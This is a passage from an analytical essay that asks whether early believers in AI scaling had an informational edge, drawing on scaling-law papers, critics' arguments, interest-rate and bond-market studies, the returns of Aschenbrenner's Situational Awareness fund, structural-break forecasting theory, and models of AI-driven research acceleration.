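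He also seems to have misjudged how far the error had fallen. He wrote that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's error, but his figure for GPT-2 is in bits, while the OpenAI formula he used for GPT-3 appears to give nats, a unit about 1.44 times as large. In nats, the error fell from about 2.3 to 1.73, or about 25%, though this is only approximate because the two figures come from different collections of text. A 25% fall fits the power law much better, since halving the error would have taken more than a million times the computing power. If this is right, GPT-3's new skills came with about half the improvement in error that Branwen thought they had needed. A reader with a worked-out theory connecting error to skills would probably have noticed the difference.

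OpenAI's researchers did not claim to have such a theory. Kaplan and colleagues, who included Amodei, wrote that it would be important to find out whether lower error led to better performance on useful tasks. They warned that a smooth improvement in error could hide sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it.

The exam results that OpenAI published for GPT-4 show how uneven those changes can be.

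| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam for US lawyers (out of 400) | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 | 2 |
| GRE writing (out of 6) | 4 | 4 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 60 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

Even someone who had known GPT-4's exact error in predicting text in advance could not have predicted its exam results. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of test takers on the bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth, but the two models got the same mark for their essays on the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school. GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score on one mathematics contest and did slightly worse than it on an easier one. OpenAI found that later training on human feedback made little difference to GPT-4's exam results, so its strengths seem to have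 come mainly from learning to predict text.

No one knew why the power law held, either. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without describing its molecules, and hoped someone would find the underlying theory. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) reports that later theoretical work explained the power-law shape but not why error eventually levels off. An engineer can use the gas law without knowing about molecules, but needs to know about them to work out when it will fail, for example at very high pressure. The believers could extend their curve but had no comparable way to work out where it would stop holding.

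### An opponent who accepted the scaling laws

The believers' most useful critic, nostalgebraist, divided the case for scaling into four claims in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He accepted three of them: that prediction error will keep falling as developers add data and computing power, that it could keep falling until only the true randomness of text is left, and that a model that had learned every pattern in human writing would have a large share of all human abilities. He rejected the fourth, that each affordable reduction in error makes a model enough smarter to matter.

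His argument was about how quickly models would get smarter as computing power grew. Even if perfect prediction of text requires human-level intelligence, a model might get noticeably smarter with every tenfold increase in computing power, or only after a hundred such increases, which nobody could ever pay for. The most valuable abilities might all depend on eliminating the last tiny fraction of avoidable error. He thought larger models mainly made existing strengths more reliable and would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. He expected them to get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but to remain weak at it compared with their other skills, and he thought the improvement would lead to little.

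The believers answered that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist replied that their tests could not show this. Researchers testing whether a mouse can solve a maze put food at the end to give it a reason to try. A language model is trained to continue text, including text by people who make mistakes, so it has no comparable incentive to show what it can do. A larger model may score higher on a prompt because it is better at the task or at inferring what the person wants.

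He pointed out that BERT-Large, an earlier model about 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the tasks in the GPT-3 paper after some extra training on each one. Either GPT-3 could do far more than it did when prompted, or making the model hundreds of times larger had added little.

nostalgebraist wrote most of this in July 2021 and published it that November, with a note that he no longer fully agreed with all of it. He had claimed that nobody knew how capable GPT-3 really was, and he now acknowledged a newer method that gave GPT models a fairer test, although he knew of no such results for models as large as GPT-3.

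GPT-4 was the next major test of his view, and the results were mixed. It scored 92% on grade-school mathematics problems, against 57% for GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had included some of that test's practice problems in GPT-4's training. It solved only 3 of 45 hard programming problems from LeetCode, and its rating in programming contests was below the fifth percentile. The programming results fit his expectation that reasoning would lag behind other skills, but the gains in school mathematics were larger than his essay suggested.

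His prediction that little would come of such reasoning now looks wrong, given the 2025 Olympiad result. But by then developers were also training models specifically to reason at length before answering, so that result doesn't show that falling error alone would have been enough.

Both sides accepted the measurements of prediction error but disagreed about how it related to usefulness, which nobody knew how to measure. nostalgebraist asked the right question, which was how many tenfold increases it would take to make a model noticeably smarter, but neither he nor the believers could answer it. The believers turned out to be closer to the truth about the usefulness of larger models. Since they had no curve for usefulness, this success is weaker evidence of an informational edge than their success with prediction error.

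### Whether the available chips decided the winner

The believers also took for granted that suitable chips would exist. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than their rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Ordinary processors were good at long sequences of varied instructions and bad at the large matrix multiplications that networks require.

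Companies had developed graphics chips for video games and films, and in the 2000s researchers discovered that the same chips could train neural networks. Hooker calls this repurposing a "hardware fluke". In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Other ideas had similar luck in earlier decades. The programming languages LISP and Prolog were well suited to the hand-written logical rules that Lenat used in Cyc, and Hooker thinks this helped keep such rules popular. More recently, researchers have struggled with capsule networks, a design meant to fix some weaknesses in image recognition. These run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips tuned for matrix multiplication.

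The fluke was good luck for neural networks, but people who backed them in 2019 weren't necessarily lucky, because by then the chips were on sale and anyone could see what ran well on them. Betting on a known advantage is sensible even if the advantage arose by accident. Some researchers also deserve credit for foresight. *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a series of essays from the early 1980s, correctly argued that neural networks would need hardware that performed many operations at once, about twenty years before researchers had practical hardware of that kind.

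Hooker's argument weakens the comparison between scaling and its rivals. If no affordable chip suits an idea, its failure is poor evidence that the idea was bad. The success of large networks is therefore evidence that scale works on the hardware we have, but much weaker evidence that no other approach could have worked as well. Hooker admits that her case is hard to prove, because nobody can repeat the history of AI with different chips.

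She doubted that the race to build larger models could last. Her evidence included an image-recognition network that had nearly twice as many parameters as its predecessor but raised accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. Kaplan and colleagues also expected diminishing returns, since a power law implies them. They disagreed about whether the remaining gains would be worth the cost, which the scaling laws alone could not settle.

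### Data, judgement or temperament

Unlike most researchers, the believers accepted scaling, perhaps because they had better data, read public data better, or had a temperament that favours bold extrapolation.

Better data explains the GPT-4 forecast, and it probably explains some of OpenAI's confidence before January 2020, when outsiders had not seen its measurements. It explains the original commitment less well, because similar evidence was already public. Hestness and colleagues cited a 2001 study by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, in which a language program's errors seemed to follow a power law as its training text grew towards a billion words, and a 2016 speech recognition paper by Amodei and others that found the same pattern. Amodei may have been lucky to see such evidence early in his own work, but he had published it.

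Several organisations had this evidence but acted on it differently. Researchers at Baidu measured the curves in 2017 and wrote that the results underscored the importance of continued scaling, but OpenAI built GPT-3. Branwen observed that Google and DeepMind had the chips, money and staff to build it too. OpenAI's leaders may have judged the evidence better, or they may have had less to lose.

The believers' reading of public data was less unusual than it now seems. Hestness and colleagues wrote in 2017 that more data and larger models were widely believed to improve accuracy. The believers differed in expecting this to continue far beyond existing models and to produce general skills. A careful reader could have justified expecting prediction error to keep falling. Kaplan and colleagues had trained a long series of similar models and saw no sign of the trend bending, whereas the models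 that worried Branwen came from different laboratories and differed in design and training. Giving more weight to the cleaner comparison was good judgement, and someone could have explained why in early 2020, before the result.

Sutskever's own explanation is closer to temperament. Branwen quotes him as saying that the ideas already existed and that, given data and computing power, the missing piece was "conviction" that the combination would work. Sutskever was describing his own success, so we should expect a flattering word. Someone who expects every promising trend to continue would also have conviction. The laboratories that built oversized models for two years had it too, and it did not help them notice that their recipe was wrong.

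The believers showed judgement, rather than just boldness, if they would have changed their minds had the evidence gone the other way. Kaplan and colleagues looked for the point where their laws would fail, though they put it in the wrong place. By 2023 OpenAI was comparing GPT-4's results with forecasts from much smaller models, which would have revealed a departure from the trend. People who simply liked large models would have had little reason to set up such a check. It covered prediction error and some programming problems, but the believers had no similar forecast for abstract reasoning, so their confidence there is harder to tell apart from temperament.

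## What investment returns show about an informational edge

Some people who believe in scaling have bet on it in financial markets. Mistakes there are expensive, and every trade has a date and a price, so an investor can't claim afterwards to have held a different opinion.

Beating a market is also harder than making a correct forecast, because share prices already reflect what other investors expect. If everyone expects AI companies to buy twice as many chips next year, chipmakers' shares already cost more, and an investor who buys them and is right about the chips earns only an ordinary return. To do better, the investor has to know something the price doesn't yet reflect, which is close to our definition of an informational edge.

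But an investor can also earn a high return because a whole sector rose, because he borrowed to buy more of it, or because he happened to start at the right time.

### Alpha and beta

Investors use two numbers to separate skill from exposure. Beta measures how strongly a fund's return moves with a benchmark, such as an index of chip shares. Alpha is the average return left over after subtracting the part that beta explains. If we ignore the interest on cash and loans,

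fund return = alpha + beta × index return + noise

Suppose an index of chip shares rises 30% in a year. Ann invests $100 of her own money and $100 she borrowed in the index. Her $200 grows to $260, and after repaying the loan she has $160, a gain of 60%. If the index had fallen 30%, she would have lost 60%. Her beta is 2 and her alpha is 0. Ben borrows nothing and picks chip shares that usually rise and fall in line with the index, but this year they gain 40%. His beta is 1 and his alpha is 10 percentage points, the amount by which he beat the index. Ann earned a higher return, but only Ben's result is evidence of skill at picking shares.

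The answer depends on the benchmark. If shares in general rose only 10% that year, Ann's bet on chips looks much better against a broad index than against a chip index. The broad index seems fairer to the scaling believers, because their insight may have been that AI would grow faster than other investors expected. But investors who simply like technology shares also look good against it. We therefore need the broad index to see whether someone was right to choose the sector, which is a single bet, and the chip index to see whether they knew anything more.

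### What interest rates implied

People who expect AI to soon transform the economy disagree with investors in government bonds, according to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They define transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. Either prospect gives people less reason to save, because someone who expects to be far richer in ten years can spend more now, and someone who expects to be dead has no use for savings. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more, so real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise.

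The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to a mixture of lean and rich years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

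Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a January 2023 blog post. Because nobody is certain about future growth, they also used a model with probabilities to calculate how much higher the 30-year real rate should be if investors share a given forecast.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
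| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual US rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below even the 2.8% the model gives with no chance of transformative AI. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors were putting a very low probability on transformative AI within ten years.

Anyone who expected it sooner could therefore either treat the market as evidence and move their forecast later, or bet against the market. If real rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, and someone who had bet against it would make a large profit. Christiano had written publicly that he was, or had been, betting against 30-year government bonds.

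Real interest rates did rise. In a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in at least 20 years. A rise of 1.15 percentage points would cut the price of the same kind of bond fund by about 23%. But Halperin thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained most of the rise in rates since the pandemic. An investor who bet on higher rates because he expected transformative AI could therefore have made money for a reason unrelated to AI.

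Halperin still saw no sign that interest rates reflected what people in San Francisco believed. He also said that growth of 5% a year, which would be astonishing for the United States, would be hard to detect in interest rates. Low rates therefore never counted against the scaling bet itself, because models could keep improving and AI companies could become enormous without growth coming anywhere near 30%. They count only against the much stronger forecast that growth will be that fast.

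A bet on higher interest rates pays off only if other investors change their minds while money is still useful. If AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone before then, the winner gains nothing. Chow and colleagues reply that this could happen only if the transformation were nearly overnight and other investors didn't see it coming, and that a believer could in any case borrow cheaply now and spend the money. But no individual can borrow and spend enough to move world interest rates, so rates could stay low until millions of ordinary savers changed their plans. Interest rates are therefore weaker evidence about what the best-informed investors think.

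Later research found that bond prices do respond to AI news, but in the opposite direction from what the argument predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields (the interest rates implied by bond prices) around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

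In a standard model, falling yields mean that investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. Either would be an odd response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations, including that AI may shift wealth towards people who save a lot of it, and that the prospect of AI may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung and Paron also doubt that investors became gloomier about growth.

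The result also depends on which models are in the sample. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study by adding models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 23 open and 24 closed releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the pooled effect was close to zero. Björkegren warned that release dates might coincide with other market movements. If economists can't agree on which way yields should move after a good model appears, the level of interest rates is only rough evidence about investors' AI forecasts. That level still seems hard to reconcile with a widespread expectation of 30% growth within a few years.

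### Situational Awareness

Shares can rise with ordinary commercial growth, long before any transformation, so buying them avoids some of the problems of betting on interest rates. Leopold Aschenbrenner chose shares. He knew the interest-rate argument, since Chow and colleagues thanked him for conversations or comments on their post. In 2024, after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay forecasting rapid progress in AI, and launched a hedge fund of the same name. A hedge fund is an investment fund, usually for wealthy clients and institutions, that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices.

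*Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund began with about $225 million. Aschenbrenner reasoned that better AI would require huge numbers of chips, data centres and power plants, so he bought shares in companies that supplied them. The memory-chip makers SanDisk and Micron and the power supplier Bloom Energy made up about 66% of the portfolio, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK, MU, BE, NBIS Stocks Slip*. He also shorted software companies such as Adobe, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

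These short positions offered little protection against a loss of confidence in AI, although short positions often protect a fund by gaining when the market falls. If AI advanced quickly, suppliers would sell more equipment and software companies might lose customers. If investors began to doubt AI, both sides of the portfolio could lose money. The positions were highly correlated, so they amounted to far fewer independent bets than the number of companies.

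The fund returned 193% after fees in 2025, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026), an article on a German investment site. In 2026 it gained 439% in the first half, lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, and was up 88.5% for the year through September, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter and Still Finished September* (2026), which drew on an investor letter seen by the Wall Street Journal. The 2026 figures are consistent, since a 439% gain turns $100 into $539 and a 65% loss then leaves about $189.

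| Period | Reported return | Value of $100 invested at the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | +193% | $293 |
| January to June 2026 | +439% | $1,579 |
| July to September 2026 | −65% | $553 |

In September 2026, an investor who had joined at the start of 2025 still had more than five times his money, while one who had joined on 1 July 2026 had lost almost two thirds of his. Aschenbrenner had been asking investors to add money by 1 August.

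Most of the loss came in July. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) collected accounts of the loss from the Wall Street Journal, Reuters and Bloomberg. Traders had begun to worry that companies were spending heavily on AI without clear returns, and the semiconductor sector had its worst month since 2002. Software shares rose, so the short positions lost money too. Banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell shares to raise it.

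Suppose a fund buys $400 of shares with $100 of its own money and $300 of loans. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $40 and has $60 of capital left and $360 of shares, six times its capital. To get back to four times, it has to sell $120 of shares, a third of its holdings. Those sales push prices down further and cause another loss. In Aschenbrenner's case, other traders had also worked out what he owned and sold the same shares short, expecting that he would have to sell.

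On 30 July the fund sold most of its public shares to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, at more than 10% below market price. The fund had lost 67% in the month. It repaid its loans, closed its short positions and kept its private investments, including a stake in Anthropic. The German article reports that the shares it had sold rose by 20% or more that day.

### Comparing the fund with a chip index

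A semiconductor index is the natural benchmark for such a fund, but reports of the fund's returns mostly left one out. We can instead calculate how much an index would have had to rise in the first half of 2026 for an investor with no skill to match the fund. Without borrowing, he would have needed a rise of 439%. If he had started with four dollars in the index for every dollar of his own and made no further trades, he would have needed 110%. If he had kept borrowing as prices rose to hold his exposure at four times his capital, a steady rise of about 52% would have been enough. These figures ignore interest, and the last would be higher if the index rose unevenly.

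The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much the fund borrowed, which outsiders don't know precisely. Roytburg, citing the Journal, wrote that Aschenbrenner borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. The German article says he held about four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital, which would mean he borrowed about three. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the fund's reported size. If $10 billion remained after a 67% loss, and investors neither added nor withdrew money, the fund started July with about $30 billion. Holdings of four times that would be $120 billion, but the fund's total assets reportedly peaked at $45 billion. Mint's *Ken Griffin's Citadel sheds over $4 billion of Situational Awareness' bets*, a Reuters report, put the public share portfolio at $16 billion. Perhaps the heavy borrowing applied to only part of the fund.

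Even without loans, the fund's shares could have had a beta well above 1. By the end of September, the fund had bought AI shares again. Asianet Newsable's *Situational Awareness Revives AI Portfolio After Summer Collapse* reported in mid-November that a large semiconductor fund had fallen 16% in a month, while IREN, one of Aschenbrenner's smaller holdings, had fallen 44%. SharonAI, his largest shareholding, fell 58% in October. Singh (2026) noted in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* that the regulatory filing didn't show whether he still owned these shares when they fell.

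Call options made up about two thirds of the value in that filing, measured by the shares they covered. A call option, the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually costs much less than the share, so a change in the share price produces a much larger percentage gain or loss on the option. A fund that holds call options can therefore have a high beta even after repaying all its loans.

Most of the $10 billion left after the collapse was in private investments, which also make the returns harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares did not trade publicly until November, so the 88.5% gain through September depended partly on estimates of what such stakes were worth. A profit on Anthropic may also reflect access, because most people could not buy its shares before November.

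### A sound thesis or a lucky bet

The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* argues that borrowing ruined a reasonable bet. Companies were building the chips, data centres and power supplies that Aschenbrenner had expected, and some of the shares recovered soon after he sold them. An investor who had bought the same shares without borrowing could have kept them. Aschenbrenner blamed the fund's structure rather than his view of AI, though he wrote that being too early is the same as being wrong.

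There is a good case that his success took more than luck. He published his reasons before he made the money, and he used a general belief about AI to choose particular suppliers. Many people who expected AI to improve did not buy shares in memory chip makers. The fund was also still well ahead after its collapse, and an ordinary index would have had to rise a long way for even a fourfold exposure to it to match the fund's first-half return.

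But the same loans that turned a bad month into a disaster had multiplied the earlier profits, so if we blame borrowing for the loss, we also have to credit it with much of the gain. Anyone who adjusts for borrowing in July but not in the first half of the year will find skill in almost any fund that rises and then collapses.

It also isn't clear that the thesis was right in the sense that matters to an investor. Aschenbrenner needed the shares to be worth more than other people thought, but the construction of more data centres only shows that demand was high. The shares fell in July because investors doubted that the spending would pay off, then recovered in August and fell again in October. A judgement based on share prices therefore depends on which date we choose.

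The size of a bet is also evidence about the investor's judgement. With four dollars of shares for every dollar of capital, a 25% fall wipes out the fund, and lenders demand money well before that. Holding such a position makes sense only if the investor thinks a fall of that size is very unlikely, yet some of the fund's main holdings fell by more than half. Sen's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* quotes a letter in which Aschenbrenner wrote that "we also learned how wrong we could be". A forecaster may be right about where AI is heading and still be far too confident about how it will get there, and such overconfidence should affect how much weight we give his other probabilities.

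The fund's record is also too short and concentrated to show skill, whatever we decide about July. Many people started AI funds or bought AI shares with borrowed money, and we are looking at Aschenbrenner's fund because its results were extreme. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors with an edge had a 60% chance of doing this well over the period, and that investors who believed in AI but had no edge, and borrowed to buy shares in AI suppliers, had a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5, which would raise the probability of an edge from 20% to 27%.

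### A record that would show skill

More years of returns would help, but a concentrated fund needs many of them. Suppose a manager's true alpha is 20% a year, which would be exceptional, and the part of his return that the index doesn't explain varies by about 60 percentage points from year to year. Over T years, chance will typically move his average by 60/√T points. We would need 36 years of returns for his alpha to be twice that size, a common standard of evidence. If he instead divided his money equally among nine unrelated bets, each with the same alpha and noise, the yearly noise would fall to 20 points and four years would be enough.

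He could also make bets that don't require the whole sector to rise. If he understands AI better than other investors, he should be able to predict which chipmakers will do badly as well as which will do well. His fund could buy shares in the chipmakers it expects to do well and short an equal amount of shares in those it expects to lag, choosing shares with similar betas. It would then make little from a general boom, so its profits would be much better evidence of an edge than profits from buying suppliers and shorting software. Profits from correctly betting that some AI trend would stop would be better evidence still, because a person who always expects trends to continue would have bet the other way and lost money.

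To judge whether investment returns reflect an informational edge, outsiders would need dated positions, the amount borrowed at each point, and returns before and after fees, including those of funds that closed. They would also need separate results for long positions, short positions and private stakes, because one lucky purchase could offset many bad ones in a combined figure.

Some of Aschenbrenner's forecasts can be checked directly, and borrowed money doesn't affect their accuracy as it affects investment returns. IBTimes UK reports that his fund projected annualised revenue for Anthropic of $1.2 trillion by the end of 2027 if growth met few constraints, and $420 billion if it met more. Analysts expected revenue of $54.7 billion in 2026 and $130 billion for all of 2027. Assuming a steady percentage growth rate, the analysts' figures imply an annualised rate of roughly $195 billion by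 the end of 2027, less than half of the fund's lower projection. That gap is large enough that Anthropic's actual revenue could clearly favour one forecast over the other.

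## Which parts of a record carry over when the source of progress changes

Most of the believers' successes come from years in which developers improved language models mainly by training larger networks on more text. Their current forecasts cover years in which progress may come from somewhere else. To trust these forecasts because of the earlier ones, we have to accept two premises:

1. The believers' method gave correct forecasts while certain causes drove progress.
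2. The causes that made the method work will still operate in the period they are now forecasting.

The believers' past success supports only the first premise. The second premise, about transfer, needs separate evidence. Suppose a grain merchant has used spring rainfall to predict the local harvest well for twenty years, and then the farmers install irrigation. His past record hasn't changed, but rainfall now matters much less. He may still know a lot about soil and pests, so we need to find out how much of his success came from that knowledge.

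Doubt about whether a record carries over reduces the expected edge but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that believers in scaling are right 80% of the time and outsiders 60% when the causes of progress stay the same, and that both are right 50% of the time when the causes change. If there is a 40% chance that the causes have changed, we should expect believers to be right 68% of the time and outsiders 56%, which reduces the believers' lead from 20 percentage points to 12.

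### How forecasts fail at a structural break

Economists often face this problem, because a model that fits the past well can fail badly after a change in law, technology or politics. *Forecasting with Breaks* (Clements and Hendry, 2006) defines a structural break as a permanent change in a model's parameters. The most harmful kind is a location shift, which changes the average level of something or its long-run rate of growth. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) calls unexpected location shifts the main reason forecasts turn out much worse than a model's past performance suggested.

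Suppose a bakery sells 100 loaves a day on average, and half of any departure from that average carries over to the next day. The best forecast is 100 plus half of yesterday's departure from 100. If a nearby factory closes and average sales fall to 70, this rule will predict about 85 loaves every day, because it still uses 100 as the average. Its forecasts will be about 15 loaves too high until someone changes the rule. A baker who predicts yesterday's sales makes one large mistake and then recovers, although his forecasts were less accurate before the factory closed.

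A believer who keeps assuming the old rate of AI progress after it has changed is using the first rule, and he will be wrong in the same direction on question after question.

Clements and Hendry also point out that whether a break occurs depends on the forecaster's model as well as the world. Suppose one believer in scaling thought AI abilities rise with the computing power used to learn from text, and another thought they rise with any computing power developers use productively. If developers move to a different kind of training, the first believer's model breaks and the second's may not. But the second model is harder to test, since its defenders can decide afterwards which uses were productive.

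### Changes in how developers use computing power

People who say scaling has ended may mean that training on text now brings smaller gains, that developers rely more on other kinds of training and on longer reasoning, that computing power is growing more slowly, or that AI systems have started doing AI research. Any of these could be true without the others, and each would affect the believers' knowledge differently.

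The scaling laws already imply diminishing returns, so smaller gains from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, would not contradict them. But the believers' curves don't cover a shortage of text. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula attributes part of a model's error to too little text, and if the supply of text runs out, making the model larger does not reduce that part.

Sutskever, one of the first believers in scaling, now thinks more of it will not be enough. In Patel's November 2025 interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, he described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research with much bigger computers. He said pretraining data was clearly finite, and doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main reason was that models generalise much worse than people do.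 According to The Decoder (2025), he later clarified that current methods would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing.

Sutskever has a stake in this view, because he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which he says belongs to the age of research. But his change of emphasis makes it harder to defer to the believers, because they no longer agree on what more scale will achieve.

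The move to other kinds of training is easier to document. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Developers do this in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 was the first model in OpenAI's main series to use less computing power in its final training run than the model before it. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much computing power in pretraining as in post-training. New methods then made tripling the computing power for post-training at least as useful as tripling it for pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a laboratory that spent $2 million on the new post-training could match an older model while cutting its pretraining spending from $200 million to $20 million.

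Epoch thinks OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5 because it lacked the time, experiments and data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale. Epoch's estimate leaves out experiments, and OpenAI probably used more computing power in total to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5.

The believers' general idea still applies, but their measurements are less useful. Models did improve when developers spent more computing power on training them in a new way. However, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that most scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain unpublished, so outsiders have no long public curve to extend. The early gains may also mislead. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started with a hundredth of the compute used for pretraining,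 it would catch up in eight months, and every increase after that would be expensive.

Developers also have to choose which problems a model practises on, whereas in pretraining they could use nearly all the text they had. Sutskever suspects that they often choose problems resembling public benchmarks. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practises for 100. If he is right, someone who correctly forecasts benchmark scores will learn less than before about how useful the models are.

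Models that reason at length use more computing power for each answer, and the scaling laws for training don't measure how much that extra power is worth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for AI doing research, one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more computing power at the time of use. They warn that the estimate is out of date and combines two studies of different tasks and models.

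Progress could also slow because computing power grows more slowly, even if the scaling laws hold exactly. If computing power grows 4.5-fold a year, it takes about a year and a half to grow tenfold, which cuts prediction error by 11% under Kaplan and colleagues' law. If it only doubles each year, the same improvement takes more than three years. To predict how fast it will grow, a forecaster has to understand electricity supply, finance and local politics. According to a count cited by Cunningham and colleagues, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

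Better software could make up for some of the lost computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. By one estimate, pretraining became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. If good algorithms need large computers to be most useful, software progress will slow too.

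### Whether the regime has changed

Earlier GPT generations had used about a hundred times as much computing power as the ones before, so GPT-5's smaller training run looked like a break. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how that run seemed to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. The article also quotes Epoch's Josh You, who believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

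Others think the old curve still holds. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, within eight months. They came out so close together that their differences should mostly reflect scale rather than better methods. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute, then calculates how much GPT-4.5 should improve on GPT-4, given ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend implied. On this view, laboratories stopped making models larger because they had found cheaper ways to improve them, although larger models would still be better.

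This is only one model, and the trend came from another company's models. But You and tmychow could both be right if GPT-4.5 improved as much as the curve implied and OpenAI still decided that the improvement wasn't worth the cost. In that case, nostalgebraist's question about how much each tenfold increase is worth would matter more than whether the curve still holds.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, although the largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, or more than fiftyfold over that time. In September 2025 Epoch predicted that post-training would soon become expensive enough for developers to return to larger training runs, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that data shortages or training problems could prevent this.

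The answer also depends on what we count. A post-scaling regime is a period in which growth in training compute is no longer the main source of AI progress. Epoch AI combined about 40 benchmarks and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls roughly sixfold each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, these software gains account for slightly more than half of the combined growth. By that measure, the post-scaling regime may have begun while most people still attributed progress to scaling. But much of the software progress depended on large computers, so we can't cleanly separate it from growth in compute.

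### AI systems that do AI research

If AI systems did most AI research, the pace of progress would depend on how good they were at it. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, explain why it might not. Better AI makes research more productive, which leads to better algorithms and so to better AI. But each round could bring a smaller gain than the last if new ideas become harder to find or researchers run short of chips for experiments.

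They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. In their model this happens when the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple each year, so the return is 1. The AI gain from better algorithms is about 6.5, meaning ability rises by 6.5 ECI points whenever algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The research gain from better AI must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

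Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude had made them four times as productive. Claude models had improved by about 16 ECI points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence of any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). That is below the 15% threshold, and the researchers think the engineers very probably overestimated their gain.

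However, the threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. If we change only that rate, we get the following thresholds.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues' assumption) | 15% |
| 6 times (Epoch AI's estimate) | 9% |
| 10 times (the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list) | 7% |

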